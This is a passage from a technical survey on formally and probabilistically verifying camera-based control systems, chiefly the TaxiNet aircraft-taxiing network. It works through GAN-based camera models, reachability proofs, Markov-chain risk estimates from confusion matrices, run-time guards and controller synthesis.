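*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* trains a model to produce, for each estimate, a set that contains the true value with high probability. Sun, Yang and Mitra tested the method on a quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. When the set was too large, the quadcopter took another, more accurate measurement before landing. The team repeated the test with the pad in ten random places. With the learned sets, the quadcopter landed precisely on the pad, but a baseline that ignored the perception error landed it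 far away.

Conformal bounds depend on future runs being like the held-out runs, and changing the controller can break that condition. If a team uses a bound to design a more cautious controller, the vehicle will visit different states and its camera will record different images. The team then has to collect new runs with the new controller and recalculate the bound.

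## Proving taxiing safe with a learned model of the camera

Teams that use a perception contract can only test whether the network's estimates stay within the contract, because they have no formula for the camera. Katz and colleagues supply one by training a second neural network to generate the runway image the camera would take from any given state. With this network in place of the camera, every part of the loop is a mathematical function, so software can check the loop for all states at once. The proof applies to a real aircraft only if the generated images adequately represent those its camera would take.

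### Training a network to draw the runway

The drawing network is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning and let the generator draw different images for the same state. The team intended them to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether the image shows a painted dash or a gap.

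The training data were 10,000 X-Plane images from a single 200 m stretch of runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. The first generator used convolutional layers and had about 2.8 million parameters. Most verification software required a simpler kind of network, so the team distilled the generator by training a smaller network to reproduce its images. The smaller network has four hidden layers of 256 units and about 232,000 parameters.

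The team also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but this led to mode collapse, a common GAN failure. The network generated almost nothing but the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out most views of a dash.

The generator produces images in the format the perception network takes, so the team could join the two into one network with only four inputs. Having few inputs matters because the analysis divides the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each of an image's 128 pixel values into just two ranges would give about 3 × 10^38 cells.

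### From steering ranges to a proof

The proof has four steps:

1. **Divide the states into cells.** The analysis covers offsets of up to 11 m and headings of up to 30 degrees. Splitting each range into 128 parts gives 16,384 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees.
2. **Find the steering range in each cell.** A verification program finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce for any state in the cell and any latent values. It computes guaranteed bounds, splits the inputs into smaller boxes to tighten them, and stops when it is within 0.0001 of the true extremes.
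3. **Find the next cells.** The motion formulas turn the ranges of offset, heading and steering into a rectangle of possible next states. The aircraft may move to any cell that this rectangle overlaps.
4. **Follow the moves between cells,** backwards from the runway edge and forwards from the starting states.

For example, one cell contains offsets from 4.98 to 5.16 m and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees. With exact estimates of both, the steering in this cell would lie between −4.0 and −3.7 degrees. Suppose the generated images widen that range to between −5 and −3 degrees. The controller takes one image a second and holds the steering constant until the next. After one second, the offset is between 4.78 and 5.07 m and the heading is between −5.0 and −2.5 degrees. The rectangle formed by these two ranges overlaps 18 cells.

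The backward analysis tests whether the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centre line. It marks every cell beyond the edges, then every cell from which the aircraft might move to a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more cells to mark. In this model, an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

The forward analysis tests whether the aircraft approaches the centre line. It starts with all cells within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centre line and works out which cells the aircraft could occupy after each second. The set shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds, when it covers only small offsets and headings. This final set is an invariant, which the team found without a Lyapunov function.

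### Cells without a verdict

The marked cells are inconclusive. On the runway itself, they lie near the edges and have headings that point outwards.

Some of these cells contain real failures. An aircraft 9.9 m from the line and pointing 10 degrees outwards reaches about 10.3 m before the steering turns it back, even with exact estimates. In other cells, every real trajectory may be safe, but the over-approximation is too coarse to show it.

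The two results also cover different starting states. The forward analysis includes the aircraft that starts at 9.9 m and shows that it ends up near the centre, but not that it stays on the runway in the meantime. Both properties are guaranteed only for starting states that the backward analysis also found safe.

### Which images the proof covers

Julian and colleagues found failures with the same perception network by changing each pixel by as little as 0.028. These failures do not contradict the proof, because the generator does not model such disturbances. The generator was also not trained on images from other weather conditions or times of day, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

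The team narrowed the set of images further after seeing the first verification results. Each latent variable originally ranged from −1 to 1, but values near the limits often produced images with visible defects, so the team cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This removed 36 percent of the possible latent pairs. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, but a cut made at this stage could also remove realistic images that make the proof harder.

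To check for such losses, Katz and colleagues introduced a recall metric, the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated one. For each training image, a verification program finds the closest image the generator can produce. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. Cutting the latent range did not significantly reduce recall. The distilled generator had higher recall than the one with mode collapse, and in its worst match, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

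High recall on these images is limited evidence for the proof. The generator was trained on them, so recall does not show how well it would match new images, even from the same stretch of runway. Recall also weights all pixel changes equally, although some affect the steering much more than others. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a distance of only 0.32, yet a sequence of disturbances no larger than that drove the aircraft off the taxiway.

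Akinwande and colleagues later measured the distilled generator's error at about 0.041 per pixel, which corresponds to a distance of 0.46 for a whole image. They used only the central latent values, so the generator may be able to draw a closer image. Unlike Julian's disturbances, the generator's errors are not chosen to mislead the controller. Still, a distance of 0.46 is too large to guarantee that the steering is right.

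Comparing steering angles would be a more direct test, because the proof uses the generator only to find a steering range for each cell. If every real image leads to a steering angle within the range for its cell, the proof holds for the real camera too, as long as the aircraft moves as the formulas predict. The ranges act as a perception contract for the steering angle, and a team could test conformance on new labelled images. Katz and colleagues do not report such a test, but they found that the perception network made similar errors on real and generated images, and that simulated runs from nine starting positions followed similar paths with either kind of image.

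### Reducing the over-approximation

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak kept the same generator and perception network but made the analysis more precise. They identified two reasons the original method's bounds are wider than necessary. Within a step, the method ignores which steering angle belongs to which state. Between steps, it rounds the result up to whole cells, and the rounding errors accumulate.

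Their first improvement, composition, analyses the networks and the motion formulas together, so that each state stays linked to its own steering angle. They tried adding the motion formulas to the network as an extra layer, but this failed because the verification program's initial steering range was so wide that the tangent in the heading formula became infinite. They then switched to a program that tracks the exact relation between the network's inputs and outputs, approximated the motion formulas with linear ones, and bounded the error.

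The second improvement, unrolling, treats two control steps as one large calculation and rounds to cells only at the end.

| | Original method | Composition | Composition with two-step unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |
| Computing time | Not given | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

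The original method took 22 seconds to converge in this comparison, not 16, so that figure depends on details of the implementation.

When the safety margin is small, the extra precision determines whether the proof succeeds. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only two-step unrolling could prove that an aircraft starting within 9 m of the line and 10 degrees of its direction stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed and both new versions succeeded. However, unrolling took about 77 times as much computation as composition alone, on a system with two state variables and tiny images.

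### Why faster control is harder to verify

A controller that takes images more often can usually correct errors sooner, but these methods prove less about it. Cai, Fan and Bak also studied a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and 20 control steps a second. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

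A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but the model rounds to whole cells, so its car can move to the next cell, 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. That car can cross the full 60 m in about 100 steps, or 5 seconds, although the real car would barely move. Composition alone therefore could not prove any cell safe, even at a large distance and almost zero speed.

With rounding only after every third step, the analysis proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. Reducing the control rate to 5 steps a second made braking slightly worse but cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent.

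ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect in taxiing. Using a version of the original method, they could verify 90 percent of cells as safe at one control step a second, 76 percent at 10 steps a second and none at 100. They therefore developed a method for a controller that adjusts the steering continuously.

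Their method replaces the combined network in each cell with a linear formula for the steering, plus a margin for the difference between the formula and the network. Standard software for differential equations can then calculate how the aircraft moves while the steering changes. The formula must hold wherever the aircraft goes during the calculation, including outside its starting cell. The team uses simulated runs to choose the region the formula should cover, checks that the calculated motion stays inside it, and enlarges the region if it doesn't.

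This method verified 84 percent of cells for continuous control, but the result depends on the margins being wide enough. The team tried to confirm that they were with two neural network verification programs. For about 80 percent of cells, the programs ran out of time or crashed, even though the team let one run for up to 12 hours. Most of the other cells passed, but in a few the network exceeded its margin by about 5 percent. The team then widened the margins by 10 percent, which reduced the verified share to 83 percent. The continuous-time result is therefore not yet a proof for most cells, even for generated images.

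Real controllers update their steering at a set rate, with small variations in timing, rather than continuously. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Better models of the camera

Better analysis does not make the generated images more realistic. Two recent projects replace the GAN with a learned world model, and they take different approaches to latent variables. Here, a world model is a network that generates what the camera sees in a given state and is trained by comparing its images directly with recorded ones.

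Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that because the variables have no physical meaning, analysts have to choose wide ranges, which admit many images the camera would never produce. Their model generates exactly one image for each state. Its training gives extra weight to pixels that affect the controller and penalises any difference between the controller's responses to the real and generated images.

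In tests on four simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart and a braking car, the calculated range of safety scores was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with this model than with a GAN. The model's images were also closer to the camera's, and the controller's actions were closer to those it took when given the camera's images.

Part of this improvement comes from proving a weaker result, because a model with only one image per state does not cover changes in light or weather unless they are part of the state. Training on the controller's responses also makes the images less accurate if the penalty is too large. At the largest setting tested, the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as high as without the penalty, while the actions were hardly more accurate than at a moderate setting. Geng and colleagues note that such a model fits the particular controller rather than the camera, so a retrained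 controller might need a new model.

Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking task, the single latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range therefore covers specified lighting conditions, provided the model renders them correctly. The state determines where things appear in the image, while the latent variable changes only the strength of the image's features. This makes the model easier to verify, but probably less able to represent effects such as a shadow that moves as the sun sinks.

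They also trained a model on the taxiing images. Its error on 1,002 test images was 0.032 per pixel, compared with 0.041 for the distilled GAN, although the GAN had been trained on a larger set that included the test images. They tested their verification method on the braking task instead of repeating the taxiing proof with the new model.

That method first samples starting states and latent values to find failures. For the remaining cells, it computes the set of states reachable forwards from the start and the set reachable backwards from the collision, and tries to show that the two sets do not overlap.

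| Camera model | Analysis | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Three-step unrolling | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Forward and backward | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Forward and backward | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but one of the cells that unrolling had left undecided turned out to be safe, so an inconclusive result in this task almost always reflected a weak analysis rather than a dangerous state. Backward analysis alone settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

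In the colour task, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They had also replaced the original attention-based perception network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. The calculations use 32-bit arithmetic, and the team does not claim that the bounds account for all rounding errors.

### Calculating the image from geometry

Other researchers avoid learned camera models altogether. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, object to models of perception that researchers have only tested on samples, and use the geometry of a pinhole camera instead. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance from the image centre of

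fX/Z

where f depends on the lens. The division is an obstacle, because the networks that most verification programs accept cannot represent it exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the state of a landing aircraft by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, rather than by its position in metres. In these coordinates, a network with hand-chosen weights can draw the lines exactly. They join it to the controller, as Katz and colleagues did with their generator.

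This proof does not depend on how well a generator learned from its training data, but its images show only two white lines on a black background, without tarmac, shadows, tyre marks or weather. The proof covers a real landing only if earlier processing reliably reduces each camera picture to those two lines, and that processing would need its own guarantee.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends the geometric approach to scenes with several moving objects. It divides the scene into objects and describes how each one moves in the image as the state changes. In a double pendulum, for example, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. The method finds guaranteed limits on the value of each pixel for a range of states, layers the objects,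 and carries the limits through the controller and dynamics.

It works on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, compared with 128 for the taxiing images. At that size, finding the pixel limits for one step takes 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the system. The reachable sets contain every possible state of the simulated system, which proofs based on a GAN cannot guarantee. However, the sets widen with each step. The published examples are a pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. Taxiing would be harder because perspective changes the shape of runway markings as well as their position.

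In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) represent a scene with Gaussian splatting, a learned model made of many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. For any range of camera positions and angles, their program computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the value of every pixel. It can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

The order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. If several could be in front, simple limits may add all their colours together and make the pixel white. The program reduces this problem by working out, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. The limits are guaranteed for the fitted scene, which may differ from the real place. To prove a closed loop safe, a team would also have to carry these limits through the perception network, the controller and the dynamics.

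### Controllers that produce no state estimate

Some networks turn an image directly into a steering angle or brake command. The usual perception contract does not apply to these end-to-end controllers, because they produce no estimate to compare with the true state. Methods that model the camera still work, since they need only the range of actions that the images can cause. The controllers studied by Geng and colleagues, by Estornell and colleagues, and by Santa Cruz and Shoukry are all end-to-end.

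Safety requirements can apply to the controller's actions instead of the perception module's estimates. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the aircraft's states into regions and use the dynamics to calculate which actions are safe in each one. A verification program then checks that the controller produces only those actions. A developer could calculate the safe actions before training a controller, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate requirements for a perception module before it exists.

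End-to-end controllers are harder to repair when a proof fails. Fremont and colleagues separated TaxiNet's perception errors from poor control by substituting true values for its estimates, which developers cannot do with an end-to-end controller. Developers also have to recalculate the range of actions in every cell after retraining the network.

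## Computing the probability of leaving the taxiway from measured error rates

The proof by Katz and colleagues left some cells undecided and does not show how likely an aircraft in those cells is to leave the runway. In their closed-loop study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated a probability of failure. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates and combined it with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft exceeds each of the study's two limits, 8 m of offset and 35 degrees of heading.

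### From test images to probabilities

The model needs a finite number of states, so it divides the offsets into five classes, each 3.2 m wide, and the headings into three, each about 23 degrees wide. The centre class extends 1.6 m to either side of the line, the left and right classes extend from there to 4.8 m, and the far left and far right classes from 4.8 m to 8 m. A heading counts as straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line.

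The team then sorted Boeing's 11,108 test images by true class and counted how the network classified them, producing a table called a confusion matrix. The network chose the right position class for 62.4 percent of the images and the right heading class for 70.0 percent.

Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives a probability. For example, the network classified 2,139 of the 7,035 straight-heading images as heading left, a probability of 0.304. The table below merges the near and far classes in the network's output, because the controller treats them alike.

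| True class | Images | Classified as left | Classified as centre or straight | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position far left | 398 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Position left | 2,693 | 37.2% | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| Position centre | 4,084 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Position right | 3,304 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 66.0% |
| Position far right | 629 | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
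| Heading straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network does better on left headings than on right ones, and suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. Much of the difference could be a bias towards left, since the network classified 4,360 images as heading left when only 2,101 were. It put only 8 of 7,024 off-centre images on the wrong side of the line, but it classified 211 images as heading left when the aircraft was pointing right. Păsăreanu and colleagues' remark that the network avoids blatant errors, such as confusing the two sides of the line, is therefore almost true for position but not for heading.

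### The controller and the aircraft

The controller chooses one of three commands from the two estimates:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The aircraft's motion follows equally simple rules:

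- If the aircraft is heading straight and turns, both its heading and its position shift by one class in the direction of the turn.
- If it is pointing left or right and goes straight, its position shifts by one class in that direction.
- If it is pointing left or right and turns back, its heading becomes straight and its position stays the same.
- If it is pointing left or right and turns further the same way, it breaks the 35-degree limit.

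An aircraft that moves outwards from a far class leaves the taxiway. If every estimate is correct, an aircraft that starts centred and straight stays that way, so perception errors cause all the risk in this model.

### The first two moves

The calculation starts with the aircraft centred and straight. The model draws the position and heading estimates independently, so the probability of a pair of estimates is the product of their two probabilities. The controller wrongly turns right if the position estimate is centre and the heading estimate is left, or if the position estimate is left and the heading estimate is left or straight:

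0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.266

It wrongly turns left if the position estimate is centre and the heading estimate is right, or if the position estimate is right and the heading estimate is straight or right:

0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121

The aircraft therefore steers off course in the first move with a probability of about 0.39. Two wrong estimates can also cancel. With a probability of 0.045, the network estimates that the aircraft is on the right and pointing left, and the controller correctly goes straight.

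After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the centre class and pointing right. A second right turn would break the heading limit. The controller gives that command with probability

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

Multiplying the unrounded values for the two moves gives 0.0098. The matching path through two left turns adds only about 0.000005, because the network never classified a left heading as right. The total probability of breaking the heading limit by the second move is about 0.0098, or 1 in 100.

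Almost all of this risk comes from one sequence of mistakes, in which the network twice classifies the heading as left when it is not. Retraining the network on more images with straight and right headings might therefore reduce the risk considerably. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing was retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices. Boeing was more interested in these trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was still at an early stage.

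### A guard built from neuron values

The team also tested a run-time guard, which can reject an image before the controller uses the network's estimate. They built it with Prophecy, the tool that Kadron and colleagues had used to find patterns of neuron activity in the same kind of network.

To build the guard, the team ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images and labelled an output invalid if it was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. Prophecy recorded the values of 160 neurons in three of the network's later layers. A decision-tree learner then searched for conditions on these values that held only when the output was invalid. One resulting rule has eight conditions on seven neurons. It matched 755 images, and the network's output was invalid for all of them.

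The guard uses the rules that matched the most images. The network already calculates the neuron values in these rules, so checking them takes little extra time. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images and passed the other 9,125, or 82.1 percent. The average position error fell from 1.19 m to 1.07 m and the average heading error from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.8 percent for the position class and from 70.0 to 76.0 percent for the heading class.

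The guard is far from precise. It rejected 840 images for which the network had the correct heading class. In the class just right of centre, position accuracy was slightly lower among the images that passed (62.8 percent) than among all images (65.8 percent). One reason is that the rules target errors in metres and degrees, whereas the Markov chain depends on the class. An error of 6 degrees may leave the heading in the correct class, while a much smaller error can put it in the wrong one.

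The same calculation for images that pass the guard uses a new confusion matrix. For a centred, straight aircraft, the probability of going straight is

0.909 × 0.727 + 0.010 × 0.023 + 0.081 × 0.250 = 0.681

The probability of steering off course is therefore about 0.32, down from 0.39. (Anyone repeating this from the published counts should read 2,984 as 2,894, which fits both the row total and the published probability of 0.909.) The probability of a wrong right turn is now 0.237, and the probability of a second one after it is

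0.369 × 0.048 + 0.001 × (0.320 + 0.048) = 0.018

The probability that the aircraft violates the heading limit by the second move is therefore about 0.0043, less than half the earlier probability. Most of the reduction comes from the second move, because the guard rejected 135 of the 211 images in which the network had misclassified a right heading as left.

When an image fails the check, the system takes another. In the version of the model with published code, it stops and hands over to a fail-safe, such as the pilot, after ten failures in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of stopping is very small. If every image fails independently with a probability of 0.179, the probability of ten consecutive failures is about 3 in 100 million. But whatever makes one image fail, such as a shadow or dim light, is likely to affect the next one too, so the system could stop far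 more often. The model also assumes that the aircraft does not move between rejected images, so it leaves out any drift while the system waits for a usable one.

The pass rate also depends on the state. The guard passes 95 percent of images with a left heading but 79 percent of those with a straight heading. The model uses 82.1 percent for all images.

### Longer runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot both risks against the length of the run, and both are lower with the guard. The table gives values recalculated from their published model and confusion matrices, assuming that an image eventually passes the guard.

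| Moves | Leaves taxiway, no guard | Turns too far, no guard | Leaves taxiway, with guard | Turns too far, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0 | 0.0043 |
| 3 | 0.0091 | 0.017 | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Nearly half of all runs violate one of the limits within 29 moves without the guard, compared with about 27 percent with it. A run ends at its first violation, so an aircraft that turns too far and would then have left the taxiway counts only as turning too far. The figures for leaving the taxiway are therefore slightly lower than the rate at which aircraft would actually leave it.

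Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short run is enough because a separate planner divides the route into segments, and this controller only steers from one waypoint to the next. The risk still adds up over a whole route. Without the guard, if a route had ten segments of three moves each and the aircraft started every segment centred and straight, it would violate a limit on about 23 percent of routes.

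### Confidence intervals

These probabilities come from a limited number of images, only 398 for the far left class, so they are uncertain even if all the assumptions hold. To account for this, the team used a program called FACT, which replaces each probability in the model with an unknown value and the counts that support it. FACT derives a formula for the risk in terms of these unknowns, then finds the lowest and highest risks consistent with the counts at a chosen confidence level.

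FACT's calculation slows down quickly as runs get longer. It could not handle more than four steps within the team's two-hour limit, whereas PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse runs of 29 moves. Four steps in the team's code means only three moves, because the aircraft does not move on the last step. An aircraft starting at the centre needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway.

The team calculated intervals at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. For the system without the guard, the single estimates were 0.009 for the probability of leaving the taxiway and 0.017 for the probability of turning too far. The plots of the intervals had scales reaching 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. The intervals were narrower with the guard.

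The published code for the unguarded intervals mistakenly swaps two counts, which may affect this comparison. It counts 604 images from the centre class as misclassified to the left instead of the right, and 40 as misclassified to the right instead of the left. This swap would raise the probability of breaking the heading limit by the second move from 0.0098 to 0.0147. If the team ran the code as printed, the intervals make the guard look more useful than it is.

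FACT also had problems with very small probabilities. The intervals for the probability of stopping, which was around one in a million, did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. The team suspected that the optimisation software was the cause.

To save time, the team left out errors that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could compare, including these errors barely changed the interval but increased the calculation time from 6 seconds to 141. An error that never occurs in 398 images could still have a true rate of up to about 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

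The intervals account only for the limited number of images. They do not cover the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong.

### Whether the images represent operation

The calculation assumes that the test images are independent samples from the same distribution as the images in operation. The calculated risk is too low if the test images are brighter or clearer than those in operation, and too high if they include an unusual number of difficult images.

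The method calculates error rates separately for each class, so the mix of images within a class matters more than the mix of classes in the test set. For instance, if most of the images in the centre class came from aircraft almost exactly on the line, the error rates for that class might not apply to an aircraft 1.5 m from it.

The confidence intervals assume that the images are independent. If many of the 11,108 images came from a few taxi runs, neighbouring images would look much alike and provide less information than the same number of independent samples. The intervals would then be too narrow, while the risk estimate itself could be too high or too low.

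Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the result as an average-case analysis. A risk averaged over all weather does not show what happens in the worst weather. A later section covers methods for conditions that differ from the test data.

### Position and heading errors in the same image

The model multiplies the probabilities for position and heading, which assumes that errors in the two are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple, and point out that a confusion matrix for position and heading together would be more precise. That matrix would have 15 true classes and 15 estimated ones.

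The assumption can change the answer considerably. Depending on which errors occur together, the same separate error rates could give a probability from 0.17 to 0.48 that a centred, straight aircraft steers off course, compared with the calculated 0.39. The probability of breaking the heading limit by the second move could range from almost zero to 0.034, compared with the calculated 0.0098.

In the dangerous states, the true risk is probably higher than the calculated risk. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the controller almost never turns further right unless both estimates are wrong. A shadow or a misleading marking can easily distort both at once, and the model would then underestimate the risk. On the centre line, the effect is less clear because some pairs of errors cancel.

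The model's second, less obvious independence assumption is that position error rates are the same whether the aircraft points left, right or straight. The view of the centre line changes with the heading, so this assumption could bias the result either way.

### Errors that last

The Markov chain draws new errors at every move, even if the aircraft is in the same state as before. Simulations by Fremont and colleagues show this is unrealistic for TaxiNet, because its performance depended on the time of day and on shadows, which change little during a short run.

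An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 10.7 percent of runs a shadow makes the network classify every heading as left, and that in all other runs it never classifies a right heading as left. The overall error rates can still match the confusion matrix. In the affected runs, the controller turns right on the first move unless the position estimate is right, and the same applies on the second. If the position errors are still new at each move, the aircraft breaks the heading limit by the second move with probability

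0.107 × 0.852 × 0.340 = 0.031

This is three times the probability with new errors at every move.

A model with new errors at every move can underestimate the risk of an early failure and overestimate the share of long runs that fail. When errors last, failures are concentrated in the affected runs, which are only 10.7 percent of the total. With new errors at every move, all runs have the same chance of failing, and 25 percent of them break the heading limit within 29 moves.

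Evidence from cars also suggests that the duration of errors matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with imperfect detection. Increasing the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75 percent. The longest period without a detection had a much stronger effect on collisions.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* partly addresses this problem by using separate error rates for each condition. Its bound on the failure probability depends on the length of the run and holds for any sequence of bright and dark conditions. But within each condition, the model still draws new errors at every move. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses intervals instead of single probabilities,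 but it also draws the environment afresh at each time step.

### The effect of coarse classes

The model can overestimate the risk because its aircraft moves in large jumps. One wrong turn takes it from the centre class to a position at least 1.6 m off the line and a heading at least 11.7 degrees off. A real aircraft might turn only a few degrees before the controller used the next image to correct the mistake. The classes also exaggerate small errors near a boundary. If the aircraft is 1.5 m to the right of the line and the network estimates 1.7 m, the 20 cm error puts it in the wrong position class, and the controller may turn left.

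In other situations, the model underestimates the risk. An aircraft 7.9 m to the right and pointing 11 degrees outwards counts as far right and straight. If it goes straight, the model leaves it in the same state, however many times it does so. A real aircraft would cross the 8 m limit after about half a metre. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the aircraft move to every cell it could possibly reach, but in this model each command leads to exactly one state. The calculated probability is therefore an estimate, not an upper limit.

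Error rates depend on the state, so they can also vary within a class. A single rate for a band 3.2 m wide could hide a much higher rate at the band's outer edge, where errors are most dangerous.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues tested how much these simplifications matter for an emergency-braking system in CARLA that uses a neural network to detect an obstacle ahead. They built their models from 181,000 images and compared them with 500 simulated braking runs, 330 of which ended in a crash. When a model used a single detection probability for each distance class, its range for the probability of safety never contained the true value, whatever the class width. Adding confidence intervals for the detection probabilities fixed this only when the classes were narrow. Widening the intervals further, to allow for changes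 in the detection rate within a class, gave ranges that contained the true value for every class width, but the ranges were large for wide classes.

In the TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues used single probabilities for most of their results and confidence intervals for the shortest runs. They did not allow for changes within a class, an omission that Cleaveland and colleagues criticise. The braking results do not show how wrong the TaxiNet figures are, or in which direction.

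Narrower classes would reduce these errors but need more data. If the team had divided its 11,108 images among 101 position bands, each band would have had only about 110 images on average, and the confidence intervals would have been much wider.

### Choosing a controller with the same kind of model

The model can also help designers choose a controller that suits the network's errors, because it can reveal side effects that accuracy alone would not. With TaxiNet, only 46 percent of the images classified as heading left actually were. A designer might therefore make the controller go straight instead of turning right when the estimates are centre and left. In the Markov chain, this reduces the probability of turning too far within three moves from 0.017 to about 0.00002. But it raises the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.0091 to 0.029, because the controller now often fails to correct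 a real left heading.

A method called DeepDECS searches for good compromises of this kind automatically. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, describe three stages:

1. Run one or more checks on each test image or other input, and build a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results.
2. Add these error rates to a Markov chain that describes the system with perfect perception.
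3. Search for controllers that meet fixed requirements and offer the best trade-offs between competing goals.

The team used two checks. The first requires the network's calibrated confidence in its answer to be at least 80 percent, and the second requires that no small change to the input would change the answer.

In one case study, a robot moves between waypoints and may collide with another moving object. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9, but the robot should also arrive quickly.

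When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was correct for 95 percent of the inputs that passed the confidence check and only 50 percent of those that failed it. The controller can therefore use the check result to respond differently to the same prediction. With only this check, the controller has four settings, each giving the probability of waiting for one combination of prediction and check result. Trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each setting gives 14,641 controllers to compare.

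Calinescu and colleagues compared the results with controllers designed as if the network were always correct. Those controllers did not perform as their designers would have expected, and only two appeared to meet the collision requirement. Controllers that used the measured error rates and the checks came closer to the performance possible with perfect perception. Using both checks worked best, but the second added much less than the first.

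In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. It must limit both the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. None of the controllers designed for a perfect network met both limits. DeepDECS found controllers with better trade-offs in five hours on five processors. Running both checks took 110 milliseconds per prediction, which is acceptable for monitoring a driver but might be too slow for steering.

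Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can always ignore the result. The proof assumes the error rates are known exactly. In practice, each additional check doubles the number of confusion matrices and leaves fewer test images for each matrix, so the estimated rates become less reliable.

DeepDECS also assumes that the test data are representative of what the system encounters in operation. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow, for which the chosen controller might no longer meet its requirements. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method by updating the network, measuring its new error rates and choosing a new controller while the system is in use.

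## Designing a controller that stays safe under bounded estimation error

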